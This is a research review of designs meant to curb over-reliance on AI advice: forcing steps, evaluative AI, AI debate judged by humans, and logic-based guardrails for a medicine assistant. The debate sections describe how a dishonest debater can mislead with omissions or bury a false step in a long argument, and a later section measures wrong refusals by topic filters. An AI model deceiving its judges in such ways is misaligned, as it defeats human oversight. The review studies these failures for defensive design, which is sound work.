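The effect of getting the chatbot early or late depended significantly on how much time people had. With 10 minutes, people who had it from the start did significantly better than those who got it late. With 30 minutes, those who got it late did better, but none of the differences between individual groups was statistically significant. The harm to memory was clearer. After 30 minutes, people with constant access could summarize about two of the seven documents, compared with three for people without a chatbot.

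A step that makes people work alone first may therefore help when they have time and hurt when they are close to a deadline. This matters for design because people under pressure are also likely to accept answers without checking them. Zhi and colleagues did not measure whether people did this, and in their tests the chatbot did not misrepresent the documents. People's essays differed between the kinds of access, but their ratings of their own critical thinking hardly did.

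Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, added friction to each exchange with a chatbot. Friction here means a deliberate obstacle that slows, limits or redirects use. In each condition, 24 participants wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words on a topic such as nuclear power. They tried six kinds of friction, an ordinary chatbot, and writing alone:

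- writing a prompt of at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long
- drafting their own reply before seeing the chatbot's
- holding down four keys to make the reply visible
- using a slider to reveal the reply for 15 seconds at a time
- getting only one sentence per reply
- getting only questions in reply.

All six increased participants' workload and their sense that the text was their own. They also took longer on average than writing without AI, which defeats much of the purpose of a writing assistant. Participants took 3.2 minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot, and more than twice as long when their prompts had to meet a minimum length.

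Greater effort did not always improve memory. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' recall of their own paragraphs averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 when they had written alone. Replies that contained only questions raised average recall to about 0.78. Drafting a reply first did not improve recall, although it most resembles the answer-first design from the experiment with meals. Participants complained that hidden text made them think about how to cope with losing the text instead of about their topic.

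In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) interviewed 16 students and then designed Deep3, a study tool with three modes. One mode was based on the wish to talk to a more knowledgeable version of oneself, another had students compare alternative approaches, and the third gave hints. The researchers tested these modes and a standard chatbot with 85 participants, an average of about 21 per group, who tried to understand an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle.

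Students with the standard chatbot learned the least but felt that they understood the material well, which is also a deceptive effect. Hints led to the largest learning gains without a matching rise in frustration. The "future self" mode took more mental effort but led students to judge their own understanding most accurately.

### How forcing steps fail

Users may complete the step without thinking. In Chen and Gero's experiment, the software rejected prompts that repeated the same sentence, but one participant reached the minimum prompt length with strings of single letters, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier. A stricter check, such as the one for a position and a claim, is harder to satisfy with filler, but it can't show who came up with the argument. Su and colleagues blocked copying and pasting between their page and other windows, which few real products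 could do to users who have another chatbot open.

Users can also anchor on their own first answer. In the water pollution task, people who worked alone for 30 minutes wrote about five arguments on average, with 4.4 more on one side than the other. With only 10 minutes, the difference was 2.5. Zhi and colleagues infer that long independent work can entrench one-sided reasoning. People who got the chatbot for the last 10 of the 30 minutes wrote about as many arguments, but the difference was 3.4. Some of them added arguments for the other side that the chatbot had mentioned, although nearly a third of the group said they used it for confidence or reassurance.

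Anchoring can make a forcing step look successful. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the user alone is right in 60% of cases, the AI is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, both are right in 48, only the AI in 32, only the user in 12, and neither in 8. If users switch to the AI's answer in a share $s$ of disagreements, whoever is right, their accuracy in percent is

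$$48+32s+12(1-s)=60+20s.$$

The share of wrong outputs that they accept, including those that match their own first answer, is

$$\frac{8+12s}{20}.$$

Suppose committing to an answer makes people more stubborn and lowers $s$ from 90% to 60%. Overreliance then falls from 94% to 76%, which an experimenter might report as a success. But accuracy also falls, from 78% to 72%, and people are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. An answer-first design helps only if people become more selective about when they switch.

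Users may reject right answers out of stubbornness, or because a step that repeatedly invites doubt makes them suspicious of everything. The evidence on this is limited. The experiment with meals suggests a small loss when the AI was right, while Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups in how often people rejected drafts without errors.

To limit these drawbacks, Buçinca and colleagues propose using the most effective steps only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, based partly on how uncertain the AI is. This would spare users most of the interruptions, but it would work worst when the AI is confidently wrong. No step would appear, and users who were used to seeing one before doubtful answers might take its absence as a sign that the answer was safe to accept.

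## Presenting both sides of a case

If a design only makes users pause or answer first, they must find the objections themselves, and the explanation they then see usually supports only the AI's answer. Some designs also present the competing reasons. One system can list the evidence for and against every option, or a second system can argue against the first.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, uses the term evaluative AI for a single system that presents both sides, and introduces the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always recommends a decision, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but rarely offers an opinion. Of more than 100 people at one of Miller's talks, only three preferred Bluster. An evaluative AI system behaves like Prudence. It may rule out unlikely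 options, but it doesn't have to recommend one, and users choose which of the remaining options to examine.

Miller argues that recommendations make people fixate on one option. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that an interface helps most by showing the case against the option the user already favours.

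### One decision in several designs

In Miller's example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion. The program rules out four of seven possible conditions, leaving melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. The table shows what the doctor would see in Miller's design, along with versions of the example adapted to an ordinary recommendation and three other designs that present competing reasons.

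| Design | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Ordinary recommendation | "Basal cell carcinoma", with the features that support it |
| Evaluative AI | Three possible diagnoses and no recommendation. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, she sees evidence for it (the lesion's colour and place on the back, scarring, occasional bleeding) and against it (asymmetric shape, itching, a recent change of colour) |
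| Dissenting explanation | One model's reasons for diagnosing basal cell carcinoma, and a second model's reasons for diagnosing melanoma instead |
| Human-AI deliberation | Her own reasons beside the system's. They disagree about how much the change of colour matters, so they discuss that point, and either can revise its view |
| AI debate | One system argues for basal cell carcinoma and another for melanoma. Each replies to the other over several rounds, and she decides who is right |

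A dissenting explanation requires a second model that disagrees, but two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and then the doctor gets no warning. Deliberation can fail if the chatbot gives up a correct answer when challenged, because it would then only confirm what the doctor already thought.

Fischer and colleagues connect such designs with the devil's advocate, a person whose job is to object to a group's plan. They cite research in which a devil's advocate improved the decisions of human groups.

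### How a program weighs evidence

To list evidence on both sides, a program has to work out which side each fact supports. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called the weight of evidence. It compares how often a feature $x$ occurs when a hypothesis $h$ is true with how often it occurs when $h$ is false:

$$\text{woe}(h\mid x)=\log\frac{P(x\mid h)}{P(x\mid \text{not } h)}.$$

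A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a third of the houses in a town are expensive, and 60% of the expensive houses are new, compared with 20% of the others. An expensive house is three times as likely to be new as any other house, so the weight of a house being new is $\log 3$. Learning that a house is new raises the probability that it is expensive from 33% to 60%.

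The program then adds up the weights of all the features as if the features were independent, but often they aren't. Well-built houses tend to have good kitchens, for example, so adding both weights counts some of the same evidence twice and makes the case look stronger than it is.

### Two tests with different results

Le and colleagues had 302 people judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw an AI's prediction and the evidence about it. The other two groups saw no prediction. One saw the same evidence as the first group, and the other saw the evidence about all three price levels. The AI was wrong about half the houses.

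| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with right predictions | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time for the task (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Compared with an ordinary recommendation, showing evidence for all prices lowered overreliance by about 21 percentage points, raised underreliance by about 7, and took no longer. It also significantly improved the Brier score, which is worse when people are confident and wrong. However, every group's average was worse than 0.25, the score someone would get by giving each of their answers a 50% chance of being right, so people remained overconfident.

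The reliance figures need care because two of the groups never saw the prediction they "agreed" with, and some of their agreement was chance. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the design breaks even when the AI is wrong about 24% of the time, or about 39% if people who avoid the AI's mistake find the right price only half the time. The design therefore has an unusually good chance to help when the AI is wrong half the time.

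Hiding the prediction also doesn't protect users from misleading evidence. In a follow-up study, Le and colleagues asked 95 people to explain their choices. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. The participants all chose medium, but the price was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. Kornowicz had 375 people in Germany estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. The evaluative AI group had to click buttons to see the evidence for and against. He measured workload with a standard questionnaire, scored here from 0 to 1.

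| | Brier score | Seconds per case | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 | 0.26 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 | 0.28 |
| Evidence, shown automatically | 0.185 | 56 | 0.29 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 0.27 |
| Evaluative AI, evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 | 0.28 |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or workload. Each person made only four estimates, however, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. People took significantly longer with any of the three kinds of evidence than with a recommendation alone. In the evaluative AI group, only 57 of 91 people opened the evidence on both sides every time.

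When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three of the individual's characteristics on average, and those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. He suggests that people left some of their thinking to the AI, which the design was supposed to prevent. But they may have mentioned fewer characteristics only because they also had the AI's evidence to write about.

The AI's error rate may help explain why the two experiments had conflicting results. Kornowicz's AI would have been wrong about 5 of the 20 individuals in his sample, an error rate of 25%, which is close to the break-even point of 24% from the house study. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, though.

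Evidence from professionals is no more encouraging. Fischer and colleagues describe a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which evidence for and against a diagnosis did little to improve physicians' accuracy but made them more confident in their final decisions. Miller warns that people may ignore the evidence, as they often ignore explanations, and that his design is unlikely to reduce mental effort. He recommends it for serious decisions that people make rarely and have time to explore.

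### Why a lie should be easier to refute than to sustain

In evaluative AI, the same program supplies both sides, so a fault in its data can distort both. AI debate assigns each side to a different debater, usually a copy of the same model, and a human or a weaker model judges the debate. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. An opposing debater might also protect ordinary users, who often can't tell on their own when a persuasive explanation supports a wrong answer.

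The proposal depends on the idea that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. The argument runs as follows:

1. No sound argument leads to a false answer, so any logically valid argument for it contains a false premise.
2. An opponent with the same knowledge and skill can find that premise.
3. The judge can check one disputed premise more easily than the whole question.
4. The debater with the true answer therefore tends to win, and a debater that wants to win does better by being truthful.

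Only the first step is a matter of logic, and it covers less than it seems to, because a debater can mislead with true statements that omit something. The opponent then has to supply the omitted information.

The second step requires debaters of roughly equal skill, and the third requires evidence that the judge can check and an argument that the judge can follow. A dishonest debater can attack true claims too, so the judge has to distinguish justified objections from unjustified ones. Suppose a false answer rests on five false claims and a true answer on five true ones, and each debater objects to all of the other's claims. The judge accepts each justified objection with probability $d$ and each unjustified one with probability $f$, independently of the rest. The probabilities that the judge accepts at least one objection to the false answer and to the true answer are

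$$1-(1-d)^5\quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-f)^5.$$

If $d$ is 40% and $f$ is 10%, the false answer has a 92% chance of losing at least one claim and the true answer has a 41% chance, so the truth has a large advantage. If both $d$ and $f$ are 30%, the chance is 83% for each answer and the advantage disappears. Longer debates don't help a judge who can't tell good objections from bad ones. They can also hurt, because a dishonest debater may spread an argument over so many steps that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the false step.

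Without an opponent, the truth does not seem to be much more persuasive than a lie. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a single AI adviser. Arguing for the right answer was an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. When participants weren't told which answers were right, an adviser that had been wrong every time persuaded them in 48% of cases, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. When they got feedback after each conversation, the figures were 21% for the wrong adviser and 67% for the right one. The argument for debate relies on an opponent to expose the lie, so these results don't refute it, but they suggest that truth's advantage in a debate has to come mostly from the opponent.

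### Debates before human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser defends an answer the researchers assigned to it. That answer is wrong about half the time. Three experiments made this comparison with human judges.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two AI debaters spent three rounds defending different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they could read but the judges could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text, so the judges could tell which quotations were accurate.

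*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested AI debate on claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. The AI debaters cited sources, and the judges could question them between rounds.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 participants, some of them in groups, judged statements about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no private text to quote from. Each judge saw only one debate. The table shows the share of correct answers from individual judges before and after hearing the AI.

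| | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Khan and colleagues took their starting figure from separate judgements made without any AI arguments. In all three experiments, judges were about 9 or 10 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser.

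The results from the stories are the most impressive, but they come from favourable conditions. Khan and colleagues trained their judges and kept 21 of the original 30, chosen partly for the quality of their explanations. They also warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story. Letting judges ask questions during the debate did not affect their accuracy, which is surprising if debate works by getting people to reason actively.

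Carro and colleagues' experiment is closer to the situation of a user asking about an unfamiliar subject, and accuracy was much lower. Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have given 50%. Those who saw a debate improved by 16 points, but they started almost 9 points below chance and could have gained that much by tossing a coin. The rise was statistically significant, and the single adviser produced no such rise, but that alone doesn't establish that the two methods differ.

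On COVID-19, the benefit of debate depended partly on what judges already believed. Those with mainstream views were right in 71% of cases after a debate and 56% after hearing a single adviser. For sceptics, the figures were 69% and 64%. Rahman and colleagues report in their text that this smaller difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), but they describe it as significant in a chart caption.

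### An adviser that is usually right

An adviser that is wrong half the time is a useful test of whether people can resist a false argument, but it is a poor model of a current chatbot. Rahman and colleagues' detailed results make a fairer comparison possible. Judges were right in 84% of sessions when the single adviser defended the truth and in 37% when it defended a falsehood. If the adviser is right in a share $r$ of cases, their expected accuracy in percent is

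$$84r+37(1-r)=37+47r.$$

This equals the 70% accuracy after a debate when $r$ is about 70%. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, people would be right about 79% of the time, so they would do better without the debate. The calculation assumes that people respond to a reliable adviser as they did to this one. They might learn to follow it more often, which would make debate even less attractive on average but leave them more exposed to the adviser's mistakes.

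Debate therefore protects people against an unreliable adviser but makes a reliable one less helpful. That may be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than missing a right one, or if the user has no idea how reliable the adviser is.

### False balance

Debate is less accurate than a truthful adviser, which is a sign of false balance, the presentation of two positions as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one. A debate gives a settled fact and its denial the same number of words. This can deceive people even if each statement is accurate, because they may conclude that experts are evenly divided.

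In the COVID-19 experiment, about 13% of judges with mainstream views who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one after a debate. With a single adviser, 36% did, because the adviser often argued for the falsehood with nobody to contradict it. The figures don't measure how many would have switched without hearing any arguments.

Designers can reduce false balance by showing how strong the evidence is. Le and colleagues describe a seven-level scale, from decisive evidence against an option to decisive evidence for it, and Miller's program removes unlikely options altogether. But both methods make users depend on the program's judgement again, and that judgement can be wrong, as in the example of the house with misleading evidence. The right answer may also be missing from the debate, as it was when contrastive explanations compared one wrong exercise with another.

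### A better debater on the wrong side

Debate can fail even when both positions deserve a hearing, if the debater with the wrong answer is more persuasive. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess organizations use to predict who will win a game. Let $A$ be the number of rating points a debater gains by having the true answer, and $S$ the number by which its opponent is otherwise the stronger debater. The probability that the true answer wins is

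$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(S-A)/400}}.$$

If $A$ is 100 points, the true answer wins 64% of the time when the debaters are equally strong, but only 36% of the time when the debater arguing against it is 200 points stronger.

Experiments in which a model debates a copy of itself largely avoid this problem. With AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones. This supports the argument for debate as long as both sides improve together. Among human judges, the most common cause of a wrong verdict was that the debater with the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Outside an experiment, a company could build a very persuasive system to defend its product, and users might have only a weaker one to argue against it.

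Debate can also fail because of the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that judges' biases undermine the method. The biases it examines include a tendency to overlook fallacies. Using several judges may help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was less reliable. When similar judges discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. More diverse groups showed the opposite pattern.

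## Rules on subjects and claims, written in logic

Questions, pauses and debates rely on the user to catch errors. Designers can also restrict what the system talks about and what it claims, so that fewer false statements reach the user. A thematic boundary limits the subjects the system may discuss. For example, a medicine information assistant might discuss doses and side effects but refuse to diagnose a rash. A semantic boundary limits what the system may assert or imply, even on a permitted subject. It might stop the same assistant from calling a medicine "safe" without evidence.

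These are working definitions, not established names for a remedy against deception. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, similarly pairs a list of authorised topics with a "semantic firewall" that compares messages by meaning, so that a benefits chatbot refuses to discuss cybersecurity techniques however the user phrases the request. But this design is meant to protect the chatbot from attackers rather than to prevent false beliefs in users, and "semantic" describes how the filter reads messages, not a limit on claims. Narwane and colleagues, who write about deception, instead propose friction, awareness and intervention tools.

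*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, defines deception in a way that a semantic boundary could use. A system deceives, intentionally or not, if it commits itself to something unreliable relative to a "reference basis", the documents and other material that the audit treats as true. The definition also covers how the system presents its evidence, so a chatbot that claims to have checked a leaflet it never opened is deceptive even if its answer is right. A designer could extend the boundary to what the system implies about itself, for instance that it has feelings.

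### Three requests to a medicine assistant

Suppose the assistant may discuss doses, side effects and combinations of medicines. Its knowledge base, $K$, contains three statements, each with its source:

- A certain cold powder contains paracetamol (powder leaflet).
- A certain brand of tablets contains paracetamol (tablet leaflet).
- People should not take two products containing paracetamol together (tablet leaflet).

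Let $A$ be the set of allowed subjects, and let $K\models c$ mean that $K$ entails the claim $c$, so that $c$ must be true if everything in $K$ is. The two boundaries are then

$$\text{InScope}(r)\leftrightarrow \text{subject}(r)\in A$$

$$\text{MayClaim}(c)\leftrightarrow (K\models c)\wedge \text{HasSource}(c).$$

The assistant answers a request $r$ if $r$ is in scope and the rules permit a claim that answers it. Otherwise, the assistant declines and gives the reason.

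| Request | In scope? | Does $K$ settle it? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take the cold powder with my tablets? | Yes | Yes | No. Both contain paracetamol, and you should not take two such products together. (Links to both leaflets) |
| Can I take the cold powder with St John's wort? | Yes | No | My sources do not cover this combination. That does not mean it is safe. Please ask a pharmacist. |
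| Is this rash measles? | No | Not checked | I can give information about medicines but cannot diagnose an illness. Please ask a doctor. |

Neither leaflet mentions the powder and the tablets together, so the assistant must derive its first answer from all three statements. The derivation is logically valid, but it is sound only if the leaflets are correct and up to date. The assistant should cite a source for each premise, because a link to one leaflet wouldn't let the user check the whole inference.

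The request about St John's wort shows why the rules have to distinguish missing evidence from evidence of safety. $K$ entails neither that the combination is harmful nor that it is harmless. A train that isn't listed in a railway timetable probably doesn't run, so it is reasonable to treat a missing entry as a "no". A medicine assistant that did the same would tell users that every combination missing from its leaflets was harmless.

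The rules also judge each claim separately, so they don't stop the assistant from misleading by omission. Another rule could require every reply that states a benefit to include the serious warnings. But the rule writers have to anticipate each misleading implication of this kind, and ordinary language allows many.

If a user types that the powder contains no paracetamol and the assistant adds this to $K$, the knowledge base contradicts itself. In classical logic a contradiction entails every claim, so the entailment condition would no longer exclude anything. *CivicShield* would help here because it tags user input and retrieved documents as untrusted and requires additional validation for output that depends on them.

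### Topic rails

Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, describe an open-source toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA that puts a program between the user and the language model. Developers write limits, or "rails", in a language called Colang, which mixes English with the programming language Python. A question about a rash would go through three steps:

1. The language model summarises the message in a short standard phrase, such as "ask for diagnosis". To guide it, the program finds the developer's most similar examples and includes them in the prompt.
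2. If the phrase matches a conversation path that the developer has written, that path determines the next step, for instance telling the user that the assistant cannot answer. If nothing matches, the language model decides what to do.
3. The language model writes the reply.

Only the developer's path in the middle step works as a fixed rule. Under the medicine rules, the assistant declines every subject that isn't on the list, whereas this toolkit lets the model generate a path where the developer hasn't written one. Rebedea and colleagues regard this as useful, giving the example of a travel assistant that has a path for booking bus tickets and generates a similar one for flights. A medicine assistant that generalised in the same way from adults' doses to children's could do serious harm.

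NVIDIA's researchers tested the topic rails on 231 messages to a bank, covering 77 kinds of request, and concluded that the rails can guide conversations even with small open models. The test measures whether the toolkit recognises which banking request a customer is making. A thematic boundary depends on a different task, recognising that a request has nothing to do with banking.

The toolkit can also check claims. In its fact-checking rail, a language model answers yes or no to whether a piece of evidence entails a reply. Two OpenAI models were right about 80% of the time on a test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers. Another rail has the model answer the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree, so a mistake that the model makes every time would pass. On 20 questions with a false premise, this check raised the number that GPT-3.5-turbo handled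 properly from 13 to 19.

The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may well do better. Rebedea and colleagues also report that the three steps take about three times as long as an ordinary reply and cost about three times as much. They advise developers not to use the toolkit on its own, especially for safety.

Outside reviewers have criticised it for depending on uncertain components. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) says its effectiveness depends on its search for similar examples. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) objects that it uses language models to evaluate output, although models are biased towards their own output.

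A test of a different guardrail shows how this uncertainty can affect verdicts. DynaGuard is a model that reads a list of rules in plain English and judges whether a conversation breaks them. According to *LPG* (2026), its accuracy varied by up to 7.4 percentage points when researchers reordered the rules. Order makes no difference in logic, where "$p$ and $q$" is equivalent to "$q$ and $p$". The researchers were promoting a competing guardrail, but anyone with access to DynaGuard can run a similar test.

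### Agents built on answer set programming

Other developers give the language model a smaller role. Answer set programming (ASP) is a way of writing rules that a program can reason with, and *Conversational AI* (2019) recommends it for representing defaults, exceptions and preferences. *Reliable Conversational Agents under ASP Control that Understand Natural Language* (Zeng, 2025) describes chatbots in which a language model turns the user's message into logical statements. A separate reasoning program checks these statements for contradictions and missing information, then chooses the next step. A second language model puts that step into words.

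The medicine rules could look like this:

```
answer(R,C) :- in_scope(R), replies_to(C,R), entailed(C), sourced(C).
answered(R) :- answer(R,C).
decline(R,out_of_scope) :- request(R), not in_scope(R).
decline(R,unsupported)  :- request(R), in_scope(R), not answered(R).
```

Here `:-` means "if", and `not` means that the program cannot show something to be true. This kind of "not" is suitable for deciding when to decline, but it would be dangerous in a rule such as `safe(X,Y) :- not harmful(X,Y)`. With that rule, the program would classify the powder as safe with St John's wort because no leaflet mentions the combination. Answer set programming has another form of negation for things known to be false, but the person writing the rules has to choose the right one.

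Defaults and exceptions suit medicine well. A rule might allow eight tablets a day unless the person is a child or has liver disease. If a user asks about the dose without giving an age, the reasoning program can detect that the age is missing and have the chatbot ask for it. An ordinary chatbot might answer as if the user were an adult.

Researchers have built several such systems. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) mentions one that carries out tasks, one for social conversation, and an earlier chatbot from a competition run by Amazon. Zeng believes that using language models only as translators is the best way to make chatbots reliable. Even then, the model that writes the reply could turn "do not take these together" into "it's usually best not to take these together". The reasoning program approves the instruction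 before the reply is written, so a semantic boundary also needs a check on the finished text.

### Formal checks on the finished answer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells such a check under the name Automated Reasoning checks. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a customer's policy consists of logical rules, variables and, optionally, custom variable types. The product uses a language model to convert a written policy into SMT-LIB, a standard format for programs that work out whether a set of conditions can all be true together, according to *VERAFI* (2025).

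The possible findings, which AWS lists in *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*, include four that correspond closely to the medicine example. In simplified form:

| Finding | Logical condition | Claim in the medicine example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | $K\models c$ | You should not take the powder with the tablets. |
| Invalid | $K\models\neg c$ | You can take the powder with the tablets. |
| Satisfiable | $K$ entails neither $c$ nor $\neg c$ | You can take the powder with St John's wort. |
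| Impossible | The premises contradict each other | Any claim, if $K$ states both that the powder contains paracetamol and that it doesn't |

The developer still has to decide what the application does with each finding. The medicine rules permit only valid claims. Blocking only invalid claims would let through the reassurance about St John's wort, because nothing in the policy contradicts it.

*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (AWS, 2024) promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (AWS, 2025) made the more defensible claim that responses are guaranteed to follow the customer's rules. A proof can establish that a claim follows from a policy, but not that the policy is true. AWS states in its documentation that a "valid" result covers only the parts of a text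 that the policy captures, and that the checks ignore unrelated content and cannot detect an off-topic response. A developer who wants to restrict topics therefore needs a separate filter.

AWS also advertises accuracy of "up to 99%" in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). This is the seller's own best-case figure, not an independent result. Even a check that averaged 99% accuracy could miss a large share of the errors. For example, if 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the check misjudges ten, all ten could be wrong answers that it passes, which would be a fifth of the errors.

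### Errors in translation

In all these systems, a language model has to translate sentences into terms the rules can use, and this step can fail even when the logic works correctly. Suppose a user asks whether she can take the powder a few hours after the tablets. If the model translates this as taking them "together", the assistant answers no, although the leaflet may allow taking them several hours apart. If the model finds no matching term, the assistant replies that its sources don't cover the question.

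*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a trade-off in translating rules into logic. Fixed templates translate reliably but can express less, while neural networks can handle ordinary language but don't guarantee a correct translation. The paper's own system translates into a logic for rules about time, such as a rule that the assistant must ask for the user's age before it states a dose. It uses formal verification to train the translator and to filter its output.

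Translation errors can also go unnoticed when a developer tests only the final verdicts. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a formal check on the actions of AI agents, cites work by Singh and colleagues on wrong translations that leave the verdict unchanged. For example, a model might confuse the powder with the tablets in a question about taking both. The verdict would be the same, because the rule applies in either order, but the same confusion would produce a wrong answer about the powder's side effects.

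AWS lets customers set a confidence threshold for translations, according to its *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes two tools that AWS added in June 2026. One rewrites the descriptions of variables to reduce ambiguous translations, so AWS evidently considers ambiguity a practical problem. The other revises a policy until it passes the customer's tests, which helps only to the extent that the customer thought of the right tests.

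Another approach carries the uncertainty through to the verdict. Chatterji and Wang (2026), in *PL-Guard*, have a language model estimate the probability of each relevant fact, and a logic program then combines the estimates according to the rules. Suppose the model is 95% sure that a request is in scope and 90% sure that a leaflet supports the answer. If the two are independent, the probability that both conditions hold is

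$$0.95\times0.90=0.855.$$

The assistant would answer if the developer required 85% certainty, but not if the developer required 90%.

In Chatterji and Wang's own test, their method reduced the rate at which a model complied with unsafe requests from 22.0% to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% when a language model made the whole judgement. They wrote the policy by hand, and another language model scored the results. The results are encouraging for separating facts from rules, but the test covered unsafe requests, not false claims. The compliance rate also doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would score 0%.

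### Missing rules and wrong refusals

The effect of a gap in the rules depends on how the system handles claims that the rules neither entail nor contradict. Suppose the leaflets don't mention alcohol. An assistant that makes only entailed claims will decline to answer a question about it, even if any pharmacist could answer. An assistant that blocks only contradictions may give an invented answer. The first assistant is safer, but it can still give a dangerous answer if a rule lacks an exception. If the rule allowing adults eight tablets a day omits liver disease, the assistant can tell someone with liver disease that eight tablets are allowed, and that answer will pass a formal check.

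Wrong refusals can be common even if the filter seems accurate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests are off-topic, and that the filter catches 95% of these but also refuses 3% of the other 900. It then misses five off-topic requests and wrongly refuses 27 legitimate ones. In general, if a share $m$ of requests is off-topic and the filter refuses a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, the share of refusals that are wrong is

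$$\frac{f(1-m)}{f(1-m)+dm}.$$

The table applies the same filter to different groups of users.

| Off-topic requests per 1,000 | Missed | Correctly refused | Wrongly refused | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 285 | 21 | 7% |
| 100 | 5 | 95 | 27 | 22% |
| 20 | 1 | 19 | 29 | 60% |

If nearly everyone uses the assistant for its intended purpose, most of the people it turns away have asked a proper question. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the harm from wrong refusals compares with the benefit of correct ones. Someone with an urgent question about an overdose may lose more from a wrong refusal than another person gains when the assistant declines to discuss investments.

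A wrong refusal can also have a deceptive effect. If the assistant wrongly says that its sources don't cover a combination of medicines, the user may conclude that there is no known danger. The warning in the medicine example ("That does not mean it is safe") reduces this risk, but the user is still left with a false belief about what the leaflets contain.

*Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Hu, Dong and Huang, 2024) attributes many wrong refusals to rules that treat all users alike. In its example, a police officer with verified credentials asks for sensitive information about crime, and a system with a fixed rule refuses every request. The paper proposes giving each user a trust score, which measures the system's confidence in the user and is based on earlier conversations and checks by outside authorities. Users who score above a threshold can get information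 that the system would otherwise withhold.

This could help a pharmacist who needs information the assistant withholds from the public. But it makes sense only for thematic boundaries, because a pharmacist's credentials don't make an unsupported claim about a medicine any truer. The scoring also raises a fairness problem, because the attributes Hu and colleagues suggest include a person's social reputation and family background, which are poor reasons to refuse someone medical information.

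### Whether the limits raise over-trust

An assistant that gives honest reasons for declining could help users understand what it can and cannot do, but it could equally make them assume that any answer it does give is correct. The tests by NVIDIA's researchers and by Chatterji and Wang scored the systems' outputs, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

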